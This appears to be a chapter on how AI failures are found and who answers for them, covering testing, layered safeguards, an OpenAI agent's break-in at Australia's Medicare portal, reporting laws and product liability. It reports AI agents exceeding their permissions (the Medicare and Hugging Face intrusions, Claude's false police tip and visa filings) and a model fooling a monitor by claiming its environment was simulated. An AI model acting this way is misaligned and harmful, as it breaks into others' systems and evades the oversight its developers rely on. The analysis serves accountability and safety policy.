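Users are good at finding failures that are *frequent and mild*, such as a chatbot that keeps asking for needless confirmation. A staged release with an A/B test will reveal many of them within days, with little harm. A short test can also find them if someone thinks to look, since about 300 responses give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100. When users like the fault, as they liked flattery, the developer needs monitoring that does not depend on complaints.

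Testing in advance for a *rare and mild* failure is seldom worth the expense. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum once in a million responses. A test would need three million responses for a 95% chance of finding this error. With the earlier figures for reports and rollback, users would find it in 40 days, after 400 wasted trips. The developer can reasonably wait for reports, as long as it gives people an easy way to send them.

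People may not be able to tell beforehand whether a rare failure will be mild. The Insider reported in Russian that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had sent the police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 visa applications through a US government website. The applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the break-ins and said they had little effect, but the false tip could have led the police to an innocent person.

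Developers should never leave *frequent and severe* failures for users to find. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 responses, a test with 3,000 suitable questions will almost certainly reveal it. If the chatbot in the example were released to everyone, users would file 20 reports of the fault within an hour, but it would harm more than 20,000 people before the rollback. A release to 1% of users would still harm 600. The developer should test for such faults and hold the system back until it has corrected them, and an auditor should confirm that it did. For a narrow decision, a readable model may expose the fault even sooner, as in the pneumonia case. Grok's sexualised images also belong in this group, since anyone who had tried the obvious requests before launch could have seen the problem.

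*Rare and severe* failures are the hardest to catch, because users find them too late and a test of ordinary questions will probably miss them. Finding them in time requires red teaming and tests of dangerous abilities, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even if testers try to provoke the harm and fail, that is weak evidence that nobody else will succeed.

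Safeguards therefore have to stop the action before it takes effect. Suppose a model attempts something disastrous once in 100,000 responses. One safeguard stops 90% of these attempts and a second stops 99% of the rest, so one response in 100 million causes a disaster. At 10 million responses a day, that is one disaster every 10 days on average. If the developer restricts the model to trusted users who request 10,000 responses a day, the average falls to about one every 27 years. Limiting access reduces the number of chances for disaster, so it is valuable even if the developer learns nothing from it.

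The calculation understates the risk if both safeguards can fail for the same reason. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks records after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A block on internet access does not depend on what the model writes, so it is a better second safeguard than another monitor that reads the same reasoning.

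A human supervisor can also check irreversible actions, provided she does not face too many requests. The same safeguards have to cover tests, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer should not run such a test until it can contain it, even if this delays the release.

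## Who answers when an opaque system does harm

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was testing the agent and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

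Nobody noticed the Australian breach for almost two months. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an address that receives security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

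OpenAI had the agent's records, so it could reconstruct what the agent had done. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords. Services Australia could confirm the security flaw in its portal, but it learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. The public knows less than either organisation because the government has published its review's recommendations but not its findings. OpenAI has said little about why the agent went around the portal's refusals, beyond stating that its models "took actions we did not intend".

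Kwon apologised and made several promises. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI will now notify victims before it fully understands an incident. It has tried this procedure once, when it told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. It also monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. The company also promised to review its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

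No legal sanction followed. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that the decision to notify had been theirs. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, compiled from other reports, says the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution would have been difficult anyway, since computer-crime laws usually require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

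On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the review asked the government to "consider" compulsory reporting and to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by models they developed. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

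### Who could have known, and who could have prevented it

Up to four parties may share responsibility when an AI system does harm. The developer sees test results and complaints from all its users, and it can correct the model or hold it back. An organisation that deploys the model, such as a hospital, knows what it uses it for and can measure errors on its own patients. It also decides how many cases each supervisor must check. The supervisor sees the individual case and can stop a bad output if she recognises it and has the time and authority to act. The user knows what he is using the system for. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide could have asked a doctor first. He could not have found out how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, but OpenAI could have measured this.

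In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and nobody appears to have been supervising the agent closely enough to stop it. Services Australia made the breach easier by keeping an outdated portal online, and its minister has since asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. But the agency could not have known that OpenAI was running an agent without the usual safeguards. If nobody could have predicted this particular intrusion, Matthias's responsibility gap would apply to it. But OpenAI did know that its tests gave such agents access to the internet, and it could have restricted that access or monitored how they used it.

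Responsibility is harder to assign when one organization builds a system and another uses it. A hospital can say that it relied on the developer's tests, and the developer can say that it never tested the model for the hospital's use. Both then have a reason to blame the doctor who approved the output.

### The moral crumple zone

That doctor may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can serve a similar purpose. When the system fails, that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame, despite having had little control over what happened.

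In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The company had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and the one in this car, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

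Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and she was the last person who could have prevented the death. But research on attention had long shown that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to intervene. Uber had designed the job, and the law punished none of the people who had made her failure likely.

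A supervisor is most at risk of becoming a crumple zone, blamed for harm she could not prevent, when her employer needs her signature more than her judgement. If she lacked the causal power, knowledge or self-control that Sterz and colleagues require, the responsibility lies with whoever designed her job.

### When decision support removes the choice

Software that helps a supervisor decide can also take the decision away from her. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as a camera failure or bad weather. After an alarm, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last flight, every action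 led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

People with only one possible action felt less responsible for the crash than people in any other group. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. The difference was large. The published test statistic implies that the number of actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in how the ratings ranked. Having two actions instead of six made no detectable difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, and ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed only slightly.

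Accuracy followed the same pattern. People offered one action made better decisions than the rest, but those offered two or four did no better than those offered all six. The support therefore improved safety only when it left people no choice between actions. They could still reject the one action offered, but did so in only about 3% of cases, perhaps because rejecting it could not save the drone.

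The participants were amateurs watching videos, and they reported how responsible they felt, which may differ from how much an employer or a court would blame them. Their feeling still seems justified, because a person who can only confirm the machine's choice contributes almost nothing to the outcome. A hospital that finds such a system makes fewer errors may be right to use it, but the hospital should then answer for the results itself.

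### The duty to report

Legal duties to report incidents are meant to bring failures to light before anyone has to prove who was at fault. Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its use. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, without the victim having to prove anything. It has 15 days from learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for such systems start to apply from December 2027.

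The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a similar duty, which took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

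California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
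- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach would probably fall outside all three.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. He has to prove that the company broke one of its duties, for instance by reporting late or ignoring its own published safety framework, but not that the breach injured anyone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

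*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. For that purpose, the low penalty matters less than the narrow definition, because California will learn little from incidents that nobody has to report. The report recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

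A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident also does nothing about incidents it has not discovered. OpenAI took 55 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. A 15-day reporting limit would have shortened the total from 84 days to 70. Real-time monitoring could have shortened it far more, so the duty to monitor in Article 72 is at least as important as the duty to report.

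### Product liability for a defect nobody can explain

In the EU, people injured by an AI system will often be able to claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, while the previous rules still apply to older products.

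Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a system is opaque, the defect and its causal link to the damage can be nearly impossible to prove directly, so the directive helps the claimant in several ways.

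If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

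If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving his case because the technology is too complex, he only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble lists machine learning as an example of such technology. Under the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make his case harder to prove.

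Suppose a European used a new chatbot and poisoned himself with bromide on its advice. He could ask for the company's record of the conversation, its test results and earlier complaints. He would not have to show which weights produced the advice. But the company has to disclose only what it has, so if neither side kept a record of the conversation, he might be unable to prove that the chatbot recommended bromide.

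He would face another obstacle, because a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's advice is the output of defective software or information, which the new directive says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Treating a chatbot's advice as software output seems better, because the chatbot generates its answer for one person and its developer can change how it does so, but judges may disagree.

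Unless the country has removed this defence, a company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its own ignorance is not enough. Better testing therefore narrows the defence. If replaying earlier conversations would have revealed the fault, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

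The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software has to rely on other laws.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, most claims over chatbot harm combine negligence with product liability. To win on negligence, the family of someone who died has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the death. Under product liability, they usually have to prove that a defective design or a missing warning caused the death.

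One test for defective design in California, where OpenAI is based, is especially useful to claimants. Once they prove that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or argue that the victim was partly at fault.

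In the best-known early case of this kind, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in 2024. Her 14-year-old son had become attached to one of the chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the boy's death.

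Causation will probably be the hardest question in the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death. Her messages can show what ChatGPT told her about her epilepsy medication, but her parents still have to prove that she would have kept taking it as prescribed without that advice, and that taking less of it led to her death. An explanation of the model's weights would not help them prove either point, because both are about Wan.

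State governments can avoid some of these difficulties. Bot Mutiny notes that Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection and children's online safety laws, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe. A misleading-marketing claim is mainly about what the company told customers and whether it was true, so the state does not have to trace one person's death to one reply. Texas's claims, like those of California and Florida, remain allegations.

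### Can liability replace explanation?

Some economists and lawyers think liability can reduce the harm opaque systems do without requiring anyone but the developer to understand them. A developer that has to pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to prevent that harm by whatever means work best.

A small Canadian case shows that a company can be held liable for a chatbot's mistake without anyone finding out why the chatbot made it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling to a family funeral. The airline's policy did not allow this. When Moffatt sought the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt knew that he had lost money, he had a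 screenshot of the advice, and the airline could afford to pay.

Opaque systems often do harm without meeting these conditions. The victim may not know about the harm, like the two organisations that had not noticed Claude's intrusions, or an applicant who never learns that software ranked him 40th. A victim who does know may be unable to trace the harm to the system, especially when illness or another person's actions also contributed. The defendant may also be unable to pay. A small firm that adapts a free open-weight model may have almost no money, and even the largest developer could not compensate the victims of a disaster that killed thousands. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing them cannot make it more careful.

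A very rich company may also treat penalties as a cost of doing business. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, said of AI companies that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" and argued for criminal liability for the people in charge. Criminal penalties would affect people who are not deterred by fines, but prosecutors normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder than winning a civil case.

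Money is also a poor substitute for reasons when someone wants to contest a decision. A defendant held in custody because of a risk score needs to know whether the score was based on a mistake so that he can ask a judge to reconsider the decision. Compensation years later would not give him back the time. Paying a claim also does not fix the system, and the developer still has to learn enough about the failure to prevent it from happening again.

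Liability makes it more expensive to let users find failures, but how much more depends on how many victims can collect damages. In the earlier example, a fault harmed 600 people if users had to discover it, and testing 300,000 responses beforehand reduced the expected number to 30. Suppose each victim loses $100,000, and the test costs $3 million because a doctor must check every answer at $10 each.

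| Share of victims who win full compensation | Expected payments without the test | Expected payments with the test | Saved by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.6 million | $0.03 million | $0.57 million |
| 20% | $12 million | $0.6 million | $11.4 million |
| 100% | $60 million | $3 million | $57 million |

The test costs $3 million and prevents $57 million of harm, so it is well worth it to society. But a company that considered only its legal costs would run the test only if more than about 5% of victims could collect. Presumptions like those in the EU directive raise the share who can, so they can change what a company does before release as well as what it pays afterwards. They have the least effect on failures that people enjoy or never notice, such as flattery, because hardly anyone sues over them. Publicity and lost customers also make a failure more costly, but only if someone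 discovers it.

Liability can discourage a company from looking for failures, because a developer that searches its records creates evidence for claims that nobody would otherwise have brought. OpenAI's search led it to notify more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age. A company that had not searched would have had no breaches to report.

The Australian review recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents promptly, which would reduce the penalty for being honest. Extending this protection to victims' claims would be a mistake, because victims would then lose compensation when a company reported promptly. It would be better to require monitoring, reduce the fines of companies that report what they find, and leave victims free to sue.
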